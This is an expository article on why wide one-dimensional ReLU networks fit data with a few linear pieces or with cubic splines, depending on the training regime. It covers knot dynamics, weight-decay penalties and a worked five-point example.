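# Why wide ReLU networks fit one-dimensional data with a few straight pieces, and where the knots fall

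## What a one-dimensional ReLU network computes

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training tunes them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A ReLU network is built from rectified linear units, each of which computes max(0, z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. In the simplest version, the input is a single number x, one layer of units (the hidden layer) acts on it, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. Theorists like this case because they can plot the whole function and see what training produced.

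A network with many more parameters than examples can usually fit them exactly in infinitely many ways. Yet Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) note in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that the standard training methods keep finding solutions that predict well on new inputs. In one dimension, this puzzle becomes a question about where the fitted function bends.

### From neurons to knots

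A single hidden unit, or neuron, contributes

a · max(0, wx + b)

to the output, where w is its hidden weight, b its bias and a its output weight. Suppose w is not zero. The quantity wx + b then changes sign at exactly one place, x = −b/w. On one side of that place the neuron contributes nothing, and on the other it contributes a straight line of slope aw. Its graph is two half-lines that meet at a corner. The corner is the neuron's *knot*. Other papers write "kink" or "breakpoint", and Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, list the words as synonyms.

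A neuron's *slope change*, the jump in its slope at the knot, is a·|w|. If w is positive, the slope goes from 0 on the left of the knot to aw on the right, a jump of aw. If w is negative, the slope goes from aw to 0, a jump of −aw, which equals a·|w| because |w| = −w.

Take a = 2, w = 3, b = −6. The knot is at x = 2 and the slope change is 6. Now take a = 2, w = −3, b = 6. The knot is again at 2 and the slope change is again 6, but this neuron is active to the left of its knot and the first one is active to the right. The two contributions differ by 6x − 12, a straight line, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for every z. So flipping a neuron around changes the network's function only by a straight line and leaves all the bending where it was. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines*, call the side on which a neuron is active its orientation. (Their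 "delta-slope" is the plain product of the two weights, without the absolute value, so for a left-active neuron the actual jump has the opposite sign. This is an easy place to slip when moving between papers.)

A neuron with w = 0 has no knot at all. It adds a constant.

The network adds up N neurons, and perhaps a straight line cx + d. Each neuron's output is straight except at its own knot, so the sum is a continuous piecewise linear function that can bend only at those N places. Its slope at any point between knots is the slope at the far left plus the slope changes at all the knots to the left of that point. Plonka, Riebe and Kolomoitsev (2022), in *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models*, prove that the function has at most N knots, and exactly N if every slope change is nonzero and no two knots coincide. When two knots coincide, their slope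 changes add and may cancel.

Conversely, a network of this kind can represent any continuous piecewise linear function with N knots. It uses one neuron per knot, with w = 1, b = −(knot position) and a equal to the slope change there, and the extra straight line supplies the rest. Three more neurons can replace that line. Its sloped part px equals p·max(0, x) − p·max(0, −x), which takes two neurons with knots at zero and slope changes p and −p, and a neuron with w = 0 supplies the constant. One-input ReLU networks therefore represent exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, with or without the extra line, as Drabik and colleagues state.

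Many parameter settings give the same function. Multiplying a neuron's w and b by any positive number and dividing its a by the same number leaves its knot and slope change the same. A network of 1,000 neurons with the extra line has 3,002 parameters, but by the count of Plonka and colleagues, at most 2,002 numbers determine the function: a position and a slope change for each knot, and two for the line. Settings that give the same function can still get different penalties when training penalizes the size of the parameters, which will matter later.

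There is a compact way to write all this down. The slope of a piecewise linear function is a staircase, flat between knots and jumping at each one. The derivative of the staircase, which is the second derivative of the function, is zero on every stair. At each jump, mathematicians put a spike (a Dirac delta), an idealised function concentrated at one point whose area equals the height of the jump:

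f″(x) = Σ aⱼ|wⱼ| · δ(x + bⱼ/wⱼ).

A one-dimensional ReLU network is, up to a straight line, a list of spikes. Training moves the spikes and changes their heights.

### The vocabulary of training

Training starts from examples (x, y) and a random choice of parameters. The *residual* at a training point is the target minus the network's output, y − f(x), and the usual loss for regression averages the squared residuals. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeating one update,

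θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. The stochastic version estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at each step. Much of the theory takes η to zero and studies the resulting continuous motion, gradient flow, which is easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes.

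A neuron's orientation affects how it trains, though not what the network can represent. A neuron outputs zero on its inactive side, so only the residuals on its active side enter its update. With data at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and a knot at 2.5, the residuals at 3 and 4 update a right-active neuron, while those at 0, 1 and 2 update a left-active one.

An *interpolant* is a function that passes exactly through every training point. A network is *overparameterised* when it has far more parameters than training examples, and there are then typically many interpolants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates whether training reaches a small loss from which interpolant it reaches, two questions that people tend to confuse. For a wide network trained on a handful of points, the first question is rarely the hard one.

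One way to influence the choice is to penalise some parameters explicitly. *Weight decay* adds to the loss a multiple λ of the sum of squared parameters. Theorists disagree about which parameters belong in the sum. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) uses ½Σ(aⱼ² + wⱼ²), which leaves out the biases. Drabik and colleagues report that leaving them out has been standard practice, but other results require including them. A sizeable λ reduces accuracy on the training points, so theorems about interpolants and weight decay usually concern the limit as λ goes to zero.

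The extra straight line from the previous section is called a *skip connection* because it carries x to the output without passing through the hidden layer. Most of the theory does not penalize its two parameters, so tilting or shifting the whole function leaves the penalty unchanged. Hanin concedes that including a skip connection is not really standard in practice, but keeps it because it makes the results cleaner. Drabik and colleagues defend it on the ground that modern architectures typically have skip connections, though more complicated ones.

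Even without a penalty, training tends to reach some interpolants rather than others, a tendency called its *implicit bias*. In an example from Zhao's book, the problem is to find nonnegative numbers u and v with u + 2v = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, can only move along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at (1/5, 2/5), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If we instead write u = p² and v = q² and run gradient flow on p and q from a tiny positive start, the answer approaches (0, 1/2), the solution with the smallest sum. The change of coordinates is enough to produce a sparse solution, and a neuron's product of two weights is also a change of coordinates.

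*Inductive bias* is the wider term. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses it for the learning assumptions that determine how a model gets from data to a function, whether they come from the architecture, a penalty or the optimiser. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard biases, which restrict the available functions, from soft ones, which only prefer some of them. A one-input ReLU network has both, because it can compute only continuous piecewise linear functions and training favours some of those that fit the data. Whether the favoured functions are good ones needs a separate argument, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes the claim that the bias is towards simple functions from the claim that simple functions are the right ones.

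### Five points and a thousand neurons

The test case throughout is the dataset (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 3). The straight segments joining neighbouring points have slopes 0, 1, 2 and 0. The *curvature sign* at an interior point is plus if the slope increases there from left to right, and minus if it decreases. Hanin uses this sign, and so do Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), who call it discrete curvature in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*.

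| x | y | slope arriving | slope leaving | slope change | curvature sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | plus |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | plus |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | minus |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | | | |

Hanin calls the function made of these segments the *connect-the-dots interpolant*. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, call it the canonical solution. Beyond the data, it continues the outermost segments, so here it stays at 0 to the left and at 3 to the right.

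```
y = 3 |                         o-------o
      |                       .
    2 |                     .
      |                   .
    1 |                 o
      |             .
    0 | o-------o
        0       1       2       3       4    x
```

Its knots are at 1, 2 and 3, and its value at x = 1.5 is 0.5. By the dictionary above, three right-active neurons are enough to compute it:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 3).

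At x = 4 this gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, as it should. Building the last knot from a left-active neuron instead, −2·max(0, 3 − x), and adding the line 6 − 2x through the skip connection would give the same graph.

Three neurons are enough to fit the data, but a network with 1,000 neurons starts with 1,000 different knots when initialised at random. Fitting the data doesn't require training to use only three of them, or to place them at the data points. Suppose we add a tent to the connect-the-dots interpolant between 1 and 2, with height zero at both ends and h in the middle. This takes three more neurons, with knots at 1, 1.5 and 2 and slope changes 2h, −4h and 2h. The new function still passes through all five points for any h, and its value at 1.5 is 0.5 + h. With h = 100, the network has zero training loss but outputs 100.5 halfway between two training points whose targets are 0 and 1.

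In *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, an earlier preprint of the spline paper, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) call a division of the line into pieces "lonely" if no piece holds more than one data point, and they show that every lonely division allows infinitely many exact fits. A thousand knots make 1,001 pieces, and five points can occupy five different pieces in about 8.3 trillion ways, each with infinitely many exact fits. Hanin concludes that when the network is much wider than the dataset, one can say little about its values between data points without knowing how training chose the parameters.

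Trained networks look nothing like the tent with h = 100. *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) plots three functions that 1,000-neuron networks learned from small one-dimensional datasets, two of them without weight decay. Each function consists of a few straight pieces. These plots were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that training doesn't always connect the dots, because some of the knots lie away from the data points. Training also doesn't always find the interpolant with the fewest knots, because one of the functions has two knots where one would have been enough. The five points above can be fitted with only two knots instead of by connecting the dots, but neither rule is reliable enough to predict whether training would produce that fit.

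Predicting the function that training returns therefore requires knowing the training set-up, starting with whether the knots move. If the hidden weights and biases hardly change, the thousand knots stay where the initialisation put them, and fitting the slope changes is just linear regression, as Sahs and colleagues observe. The result can then be close to a smooth cubic spline, with no visible corners. If the knots do move, the next thing to know is whether training penalises only the weights or the biases too, and whether it leaves the skip connection unpenalised. After that, it matters whether there is noise in the targets or the updates, and how large the steps are, since gradient descent with a large η need not settle on the same interpolant as gradient descent with a tiny one.

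## Deciding whether the knots move during training

In the *kernel regime*, which some authors call lazy training, the knots stay almost where they started. In the *adaptive regime*, the hidden weights change enough for the knots to move. On the five-point dataset, a network in the kernel regime with evenly spread knots learns a smooth curve that dips below 0 before x = 1 and rises above 3 after x = 3. A network in the adaptive regime tends to learn a few straight pieces.

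### The balance between the layers

Take the loss to be half the sum of squared residuals, with r_j = y_j − f(x_j) as before, and follow one neuron a·max(0, wx + b) under gradient flow. A dot denotes the rate of change in time, and the sums run over the data points where the neuron is active:

ȧ = Σ r_j (w x_j + b)
ẇ = a · Σ r_j x_j
ḃ = a · Σ r_j

The updates of w and b scale with the output weight a, while the update of a scales with w and b. When a neuron has a tiny a and large w and b, training therefore mostly changes a.

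Williams, Trager and colleagues, in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, turn this into a criterion. From the three equations, a² and w² + b² both grow at the rate 2a·Σ r_j (w x_j + b), so their difference

δ = a² − w² − b²

never changes during training. Each neuron keeps the δ that the initialisation gave it.

The knot −b/w depends only on the direction of the vector (w, b), because lengthening the vector multiplies w and b by the same number. Williams and colleagues split the neuron's motion into a part that changes its size and a part that turns this vector. For equal gradients, the size changes in proportion to a² + w² + b² and the vector turns in proportion to a². The ratio a²/(a² + w² + b²) therefore measures how readily the knot moves compared with how readily the slope change grows. If δ is very negative, the hidden weights w and b are much larger than the output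 weight a, so the ratio is near zero and the knots stay put. If δ = 0, the ratio is one half. If δ is large and positive, the ratio is close to one, and a can never reach zero, so the neuron's slope change also keeps its sign throughout training.

Width matters because a wide network divides the bending among many neurons. If a neuron reaches a slope change s = a·|w| while w is still near its initial value, its output weight has size |s|/|w|, and its knot has hardly moved provided |s| is much smaller than w². Connecting the dots on the five points takes a total slope change of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If 1,000 neurons share it evenly, each supplies 0.004, so hidden weights well above √0.004 ≈ 0.06 leave the knots in place. Hidden weights well below that, with output weights of similar size, let the knots move. This is only an estimate, since the neurons may not share the change evenly, but it shows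 why the same initial scale can be small for 100 neurons and large for 100,000.

The estimate also explains why it matters whether the network's output is divided by a factor such as √N or N. When the divisor is N, each neuron needs a slope change of order 1 before the division, however many neurons there are, so it has to move. This is the scaling of the mean-field limit, which describes an infinitely wide network by a probability distribution over its neurons. Williams and colleagues note that if the divisor grows more slowly than N, as √N does, each neuron's movement shrinks to zero as the network widens.

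Sahs and colleagues reach the same criterion by rescaling. Multiplying w and b by α and dividing a by α leaves the function unchanged, but scales the knot's initial speed by 1/α² and the speed of the slope change by roughly α². Large α gives the kernel regime and small α the adaptive one. Two networks that compute the same function at the start can therefore learn different functions.

### When the knots stay, the result is a cubic spline

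Suppose that w and b stay fixed and every output weight a_i starts at zero. Each gradient step adds to the vector of output weights a linear combination of five vectors, one per data point. The vector for data point x_j has entries max(0, w_i x_j + b_i). The output weights therefore stay in the span of these five vectors, as in the earlier example with u + 2v = 1. Any other exact fit differs from the one training finds by a vector at right angles to all five, so it is longer. This means training finds the exact fit with the smallest Σ a_i².

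Take a short stretch of the line containing k knots whose neurons all have |w| = 1. To change the slope by S within the stretch while keeping the sum of squared slope changes as small as possible, each neuron contributes S/k, which gives a sum of k·(S/k)² = S²/k. Making the turn of −2 at x = 3 with a single neuron gives a sum of 4, while sharing it among 100 neighbouring neurons gives 0.04. The network therefore spreads its bending over as many knots as possible instead of forming sharp corners.

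If the stretch has length dx and the knots have density p(x), then S = f″(x)·dx and k = N·p(x)·dx, and the total cost is

(1/N) · ∫ f″(x)² / p(x) dx.

When the hidden weights differ in size, the cheapest arrangement gives more of the slope change to neurons with larger |w|, and p(x) becomes

ζ(x) = p(x) · E[w² | knot at x],

the knot density times the average squared hidden weight of the neurons with knots there. If ζ is constant, training minimises the integral of the squared second derivative.

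The interpolant that minimises this integral is the *natural cubic spline*. It is a cubic polynomial in each gap, its slope and second derivative are continuous at the data points, and its second derivative is zero at the two outermost points. To prove that it is the minimiser, let s be the spline, f any other smooth interpolant, and h = f − s, which is zero at every data point. Integrating ∫ s″h″ by parts leaves −∫ s‴h′, because s″ is zero at both ends and the boundary terms vanish. In each gap s‴ is constant and h′ integrates to zero, so the whole integral is zero. Hence ∫ f″² = ∫ s″² + ∫ h″², and the integral is larger for f than for s unless they are equal.

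For the five points, write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the spline's second derivatives at x = 1, 2 and 3. The points are one unit apart, so matching the slopes at each interior point gives

4M₁ + M₂ = 6
M₁ + 4M₂ + M₃ = 6
M₂ + 4M₃ = −12

where the right-hand sides are six times the slope changes 1, 1 and −2. The solution is M₁ ≈ 0.964, M₂ ≈ 2.143, M₃ ≈ −3.536. Halfway across a gap, the spline equals the average of the two neighbouring targets minus one sixteenth of the sum of the two neighbouring second derivatives.

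| x | natural cubic spline | connect-the-dots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.060 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.306 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.087 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 3.221 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.411 | 3 |

The last row comes from extending the spline as a straight line beyond the data. A finite network in this regime still has a corner at every knot, but with a thousand knots each corner is too slight to see.

### Where the cubic spline result needs care

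Williams and colleagues proved a version of this for a network whose hidden layer stays fixed, whose output weights start near zero, and whose initial hidden weights and biases have finite second moments. The limit is an exact cubic spline if, for each value of the hidden weight w, the bias is uniformly distributed over an interval. Independent uniform draws of the weight and bias satisfy this condition, but jointly Gaussian draws do not.

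However, their formula for the weighting function mistakenly divides f″² by the knot density alone, omitting the factor E[w² | knot at x]. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, trace this to a typo in the computation, and the argument above leads to the same correction. For equal-variance Gaussian draws, the correct divisor falls off as 1/(1 + x²)², while the density alone falls off as 1/(1 + x²). At x = 3, they are 1/100 and 1/10 of their values at the origin, respectively.

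PyTorch, a widely used training library, draws w and b from the same uniform distribution by default. Jin and Montúfar's formula then gives a constant ζ only for x between −1 and 1. Outside that range, ζ falls as 1/x⁴, so bending at x = 3 is penalized 81 times as heavily as bending near the origin. The five points run from 0 to 4, and solving the weighted problem for them gives about 0.08 at x = 1.5, against 0.306 for the natural cubic spline. To get the natural cubic spline, one can first rescale the inputs into [−1, 1] or draw the biases from a range at least four times as wide as that of the weights.

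The ends of the data cause a separate difficulty. The integral is zero for a straight line, which has zero second derivative, but a network without an unpenalised skip connection has to build the line from penalised neurons. Jin and Montúfar handle this by subtracting a suitable line from the targets before training. In practice they suggest the least-squares line, which is 0.9x − 0.4 for the five points. They also argue that the result approximately describes training on the original targets. Under their theorem, the learned function has zero second derivative outside the data.

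Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, keep the penalty on the line in the formula instead. They split the function into a part from right-active neurons, which must be zero far to the left, and a part from left-active neurons, which must be zero far to the right, and they penalise bending in both parts. If every target equals 1, Williams and colleagues' theorem predicts a flat line everywhere, whereas Heiss and colleagues predict a U-shape outside the data. They also object that the earlier theorem doesn't constrain the function where there are no knots, although a network cannot bend there, and that its proof doesn't show that convergence of the objectives implies convergence of the functions that minimise them.

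Heiss and colleagues supply that step for a random hidden layer that is never trained. They assume that the knots have a density that is zero outside a bounded interval and is continuous and bounded away from zero inside it, and that the weights and biases are distributed symmetrically about zero. As the width grows, the network trained with a squared penalty on its output weights then converges to their adapted spline, and its slope converges to the spline's slope, both uniformly on every bounded interval. They also prove that gradient flow started with the output weights at zero approaches the same solution as penalized training does when the penalty shrinks to zero.

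Real training changes every layer, and Jin and Montúfar cover this case. They use the standard parameterisation, in which the hidden weights start at order 1 and the output weights at order 1/√N. In the linearised network, which approximates the real one when N is large, the vector of all hidden weights moves a distance of order 1/N. Training all the layers therefore gives nearly the same function as training the output weights alone. With a small enough step size, the trained function is, with high probability, within order 1/√N of the predicted spline over the part of the data range that the initial knots cover. Their numerical experiments, which start from an exactly zero function, show the same rate.

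The exact-zero start is needed because training keeps only the change in the second derivative small, f″ − f₀″, where f₀ is the function before training, so any initial roughness survives. Sahs and colleagues tested this by starting one network from a deliberately spiky function and another from the usual flat one. Both reached near-zero training loss, but the network that started spiky predicted far worse on new inputs.

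Jin and Montúfar approximate a network stopped early, after t steps with step size c/N for a constant c, by a smoothing spline. The spline trades closeness to the targets against the bending integral, which has weight 1/(ct). Heiss and colleagues checked a similar correspondence on 16 noisy samples of sin(πx) between −1 and 1. They trained only the output layer of a 4,096-neuron network and compared it with the same network trained with an explicit penalty and with the matching smoothing spline. The three curves almost coincide on [−1, 1] and separate far outside it.

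### How a knot moves

In the adaptive regime the useful quantity is the velocity of the knot t = −b/w. By the quotient rule, ṫ = −ḃ/w + bẇ/w². Inserting the update equations and replacing b/w by −t gives

ṫ = −(a/w) · Σ r_j (1 + t·x_j),

with the sum over the active points. Sahs and colleagues print this law without the minus sign. That version is correct if the residual means output minus target, although they define it the other way round.

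The knots stay in place in the kernel regime because the factor a/w is small there. The factor 1 + t·x_j depends on where the origin is, so shifting all the data and knots by the same amount changes the knots' velocities. This happens because gradient descent treats w and b as separate coordinates, and shifting the inputs mixes them. Knots far from the origin respond to the data differently from knots near it.

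The set of active points changes only when the knot crosses a data point. For given residuals, the sum is therefore a straight-line function of t in each gap and can jump only at the data points. If the velocity just to either side of a data point is directed toward it, a knot at that point cannot leave.

For a right-active neuron with its knot near the data point x_k, let q = r_k(1 + x_k²) be the contribution of x_k and R the sum over the points beyond it. The sum is q + R when the knot is to the left of x_k and R when it is to the right. The data point traps or repels the knot exactly when these two values have opposite signs, which requires q to be larger than R in size and opposite in sign. For a neuron with positive slope change, a trap needs R > 0 and q + R < 0. The output is then too high at x_k and too low further on, and an upward bend at x_k would correct both errors. Williams and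 colleagues derive the corresponding condition in their own coordinates and conclude that knots gather at data points where the residual is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring ones.

### Early alignment

When all the weights start very small, the network's output stays close to zero for a while, so the residuals stay close to the targets. During this time, the knots move in a nearly constant field that depends only on the data.

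For the five points, the early residuals are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3. A right-active neuron with its knot anywhere below 2 has the sum (1 + 2t) + 3(1 + 3t) + 3(1 + 4t) = 7 + 23t. If its output weight is positive, the knot moves left when t > −7/23 and right when t < −7/23, so it moves toward −7/23 ≈ −0.30. Right-active knots that start between 2 and 4 also drift left to the same point. If a left-active neuron has a positive output weight and a knot beyond 2, its knot moves far to the right until w passes through zero, then reappears at the far left. The neuron is now right-active, and its knot moves toward −0.30. Left-active neurons with knots between 0 and 2 do not move yet, because the residuals on their active side are all zero.

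Hundreds of neurons line up at one knot, outside the data, while the loss has barely changed. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, observed this pattern in one-dimensional experiments and proved a general form of it. They showed that as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero, the directions of the hidden weights converge, before the loss falls much, to a finite set determined by the training data. The trained function then converges to one of finitely many functions, whatever the width. For K data points on a line, each of these functions has at most 2K + 1 knots, or 11 for five points, though they found far fewer in practice.

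Their theorem does not guarantee that the network fits the data. They point out that if all the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and all the targets are positive, only one direction attracts neurons in the limit, and the network ends up equivalent to a single neuron. Training on the five points starts the same way. The merged neuron grows, and its knot moves right past 0 and stops at x = 10/11. Above the knot, the neuron's output is 1.1x − 1, the least-squares line through the last four points. The residuals at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.1, −0.2, 0.7 and −0.4.

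With weights that are small but not infinitesimal, other neurons remain, and they move in a new field. For a right-active knot at t, the sum is positive between 2 and 3, where it equals 0.3 + 0.5t, and negative between 3 and 4, where it equals −0.4 − 1.6t. Between 2 and 4, knots with a negative slope change therefore move toward the data point at 3 and get trapped there. Knots with a positive slope change that start between 1 and 3 drift left and stop at 1, because the sum is zero below 1. Left-active neurons follow the same rule here, since the merged neuron's residuals sum to zero, as do their products with x. The traps match the signs of the curvature, negative at 3 and positive at 1. Once the trapped neurons grow, though, the residuals change and the calculation has to be redone.

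Maennel and colleagues model this later phase by adding one infinitesimal neuron at a time and training to convergence after each addition. They conjecture that the process stops after a number of additions that depends only on the dimension and the number of data points. So early alignment explains well why there are few distinct knots, but it explains less about where they end up.

Accounts of where the knots end up differ in emphasis. Williams and colleagues describe training in the adaptive regime as favouring linear splines with knots clustered at the data points. Sahs and colleagues saw clusters at only some data points, and at small α the clusters did not always last. A cluster could leave its data point all at once, split in two, or smear out as different neurons escaped at different times. We would expect this from the velocity law, because a trap depends on the current residuals,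 which keep changing until the fit is exact. Knots away from the data points, like those in Shevchenko and colleagues' plots, are therefore not anomalous.

### Experiments that vary the initial scale

Maennel and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons on the points x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. They kept one set of random initial weights and multiplied it by a factor λ. For λ from 0.8 down to 0.2, the learned curves were visibly not made of a few straight pieces. At 0.1 and below, they looked piecewise linear and usually just connected the dots. The estimate from the start of this section gives a similar threshold. Connecting these dots takes a total slope change of 6, so each of the 200 neurons supplies 0.03, which puts the threshold at about √0.03 ≈ 0.17. The agreement is rough, and it assumes that the unscaled weights were of order 1.

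Williams and colleagues instead varied δ, fitting samples of a sine wave for 10,000 steps. They used δ = −∞ (training only the output weights), −1, 0, 1 and ∞ (training only the hidden layer). As δ increased, the fits changed from smooth curves to curves with knots clustered at the sample positions. In a separate test of the kernel limit, they trained only the output weights on 10 points from a square wave, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, and the network approached the cubic spline as the width grew. They show both results as plots, without giving error values.

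Sahs and colleagues trained networks to near-zero loss on random data for five values of α and measured the mean absolute distance from the learned function to the connect-the-dots interpolant and to the natural cubic spline. Each entry averages five random seeds. "Uniform" is an initialisation with uniform knots and a flat starting function, and "He" is a standard Gaussian initialisation, which concentrates the knots near the origin.

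| α | uniform: to connect-the-dots | uniform: to cubic spline | He: to connect-the-dots | He: to cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 | 0.161 | 0.056 |

With the uniform start, the fit is very close to the cubic spline at α = 10 and 100 and to the connect-the-dots interpolant at α = 3. At smaller α it moves away from both, and Sahs and colleagues describe the result as an underfitting linear spline. Shrinking the initial weights therefore does not always bring the network closer to connecting the dots. With the He start, the fit does not come close to connecting the dots at any α in the table. Sahs and colleagues attribute this to the crowding of knots near the origin and to the rougher starting function. The table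 does not show how much each contributes, because both differ between the two starts.

Knots also move less than the word "adaptive" suggests. Sahs and colleagues trained networks on a sine wave, which bends as much far from the origin as near it, and found that knots did not move far from where they started, even when there were many. Spreading the initial knots uniformly over the data range cut the test loss from 4.10 to 2.28, though the loss from the standard start varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 2.25). On a quadratic, which bends equally everywhere, the uniform start made no clear difference (0.112 against 0.103). Sahs and colleagues also compared gradient descent on a quadratic target with a dynamic programming algorithm that places the knots of a piecewise linear fit directly. Dynamic programming brought the training error close to zero with around 100 pieces, while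 gradient descent needed orders of magnitude more.

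## Finding the interpolants with the least total slope change

The velocity of a knot depends on residuals that keep changing, so it is hard to predict the end of training from its beginning. Weight decay makes the end easier to predict because it assigns a penalty to every function. If training with very weak weight decay reaches the best possible solution, the network computes an interpolant with (nearly) the lowest penalty, whatever path its knots took. Training may not reach that solution, however. Hanin calls it plausible but by no means obvious that gradient descent does so when weight decay shrinks to zero during training.

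When the penalty covers the weights but neither the biases nor the skip connection, the penalty on a function equals its *total slope change*, the sum of the absolute slope changes over all its knots. The lowest possible total slope change for a function interpolating the five points is 4. The connect-the-dots interpolant and infinitely many other functions achieve this minimum.

### From squared weights to slope changes

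The penalty on one neuron is ½(a² + w²). Rescaling the neuron without changing its function, by multiplying w and b by c > 0 and dividing a by c, turns the penalty into

½(a²/c² + c²w²).

The square (|a|/c − c|w|)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

½(a²/c² + c²w²) ≥ |a|·|w|.

This is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The two sides are equal when the two rescaled weights have the same size, |a|/c = c|w|, which happens at c = √(|a|/|w|). The right-hand side is the absolute value of the neuron's slope change, which doesn't depend on c.

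The earlier neuron with a = 2, w = 3 and b = −6 has a slope change of 6 and a penalty of ½(4 + 9) = 6.5. Rescaling with c = √(2/3) makes both weights √6 ≈ 2.45 and the bias −4.90, which lowers the penalty to 6. This works only if the bias is unpenalized, because rescaling changes it too.

Rescaling every neuron reduces the penalty to Σ|aⱼ|·|wⱼ|. This can still exceed the total slope change if neurons with the same knot have slope changes of opposite sign. For example, slope changes of +3 and −1 at one knot add 4 to the penalty but change the function's slope by only 2. A single neuron can make the same bend with a penalty of 2, and the unpenalized skip connection supplies any straight line needed to correct for the neuron's orientation. The smallest penalty among networks that compute a given function therefore equals the function's total slope change.

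Training with the penalty λ·½(a² + w²) balances the weights automatically. Rescaling leaves the loss L unchanged, which implies a·∂L/∂a = w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b. When training converges, ∂L/∂a = −λa, ∂L/∂w = −λw and ∂L/∂b = 0. Substituting these into the first equation gives a² = w².

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to every function that networks of growing width can approximate while their weight norms stay bounded. The sum becomes the integral ∫|f″(x)| dx, which equals the total variation of the slope. This integral can be finite for a smooth curve even though no finite network computes the curve exactly. The theory also applies to finite networks, because some minimiser for n data points needs at most n + 1 neurons.

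### The extra term without a skip connection

Savarese and colleagues' theorem is about a network with a free output constant but no free sloped term. The minimal cost is then

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right.

The extra term comes from the slopes at the far left and far right. The slope change sⱼ at each knot is the sum of a part pⱼ from right-active neurons and a part qⱼ from left-active ones. The knot adds |pⱼ| + |qⱼ| to the total being minimized, and this equals the larger of |pⱼ + qⱼ| and |pⱼ − qⱼ|. Only right-active neurons are on at the far right, so the slope there is Σpⱼ. At the far left it is −Σqⱼ. The two outer slopes therefore add up to Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ), and the total is at least the absolute value of this sum and at least Σ|sⱼ|. A suitable split always attains the larger of these two bounds.

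For the five points, the outer slopes of the connect-the-dots interpolant are both 0, so its penalty is 4 with or without the skip connection. Now add 5x to every target. The slopes become 5, 6, 7 and 5, and without a skip connection the interpolant, continued straight beyond the data, has penalty max(4, 10) = 10. Savarese and colleagues prove that straight segments between neighbouring data points remain optimal, provided the two outer slopes are chosen to minimise this maximum. Here the best choice lowers the outer slopes by 3 in total, which adds bends of total size 3 at the outermost data points and brings both terms to 7. With an unpenalised skip connection, adding a linear term to the targets doesn't change the minimum, which is still 4. The skip connection is unpenalised in what follows.

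### Which interpolants reach the minimum

Between neighbouring data points, an interpolant's average slope must equal the slope of the segment joining them. For the five points these averages are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The slope must therefore be at most 0 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1, at least 2 somewhere between x = 2 and x = 3, and at most 0 again somewhere between x = 3 and x = 4. It rises by at least 2 and then falls by at least 2, so its total change is at least 4. Debarre and colleagues credit earlier work in statistics with showing that connecting the dots always attains the minimum.

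We can use the same argument to find the other functions with a total slope change of 4. Their slope must rise from 0 to 2 without decreasing, then fall to 0 without increasing, so it always stays between 0 and 2. Between 0 and 1 the slope is never negative and averages 0, so it is 0 throughout. Between 2 and 3 it never exceeds 2 and averages 2, so it is 2 throughout. Between 3 and 4 it is 0 for the same reason as between 0 and 1. These functions can differ only between 1 and 2, where the slope can rise from 0 to 2 in any way that averages 1.

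Hanin proves the rule for every dataset. To apply it, compute the curvature sign at each interior data point and go through the gaps:

- Before the second data point and after the second-to-last, the function is straight and continues straight beyond the data.
- If either end of a gap has curvature sign zero, the function is straight there.
- If the two ends have opposite signs, the function is straight there too.
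- If both ends are plus, the function may follow a convex curve on or below the straight segment. If both are minus, it may follow a concave curve on or above the segment.

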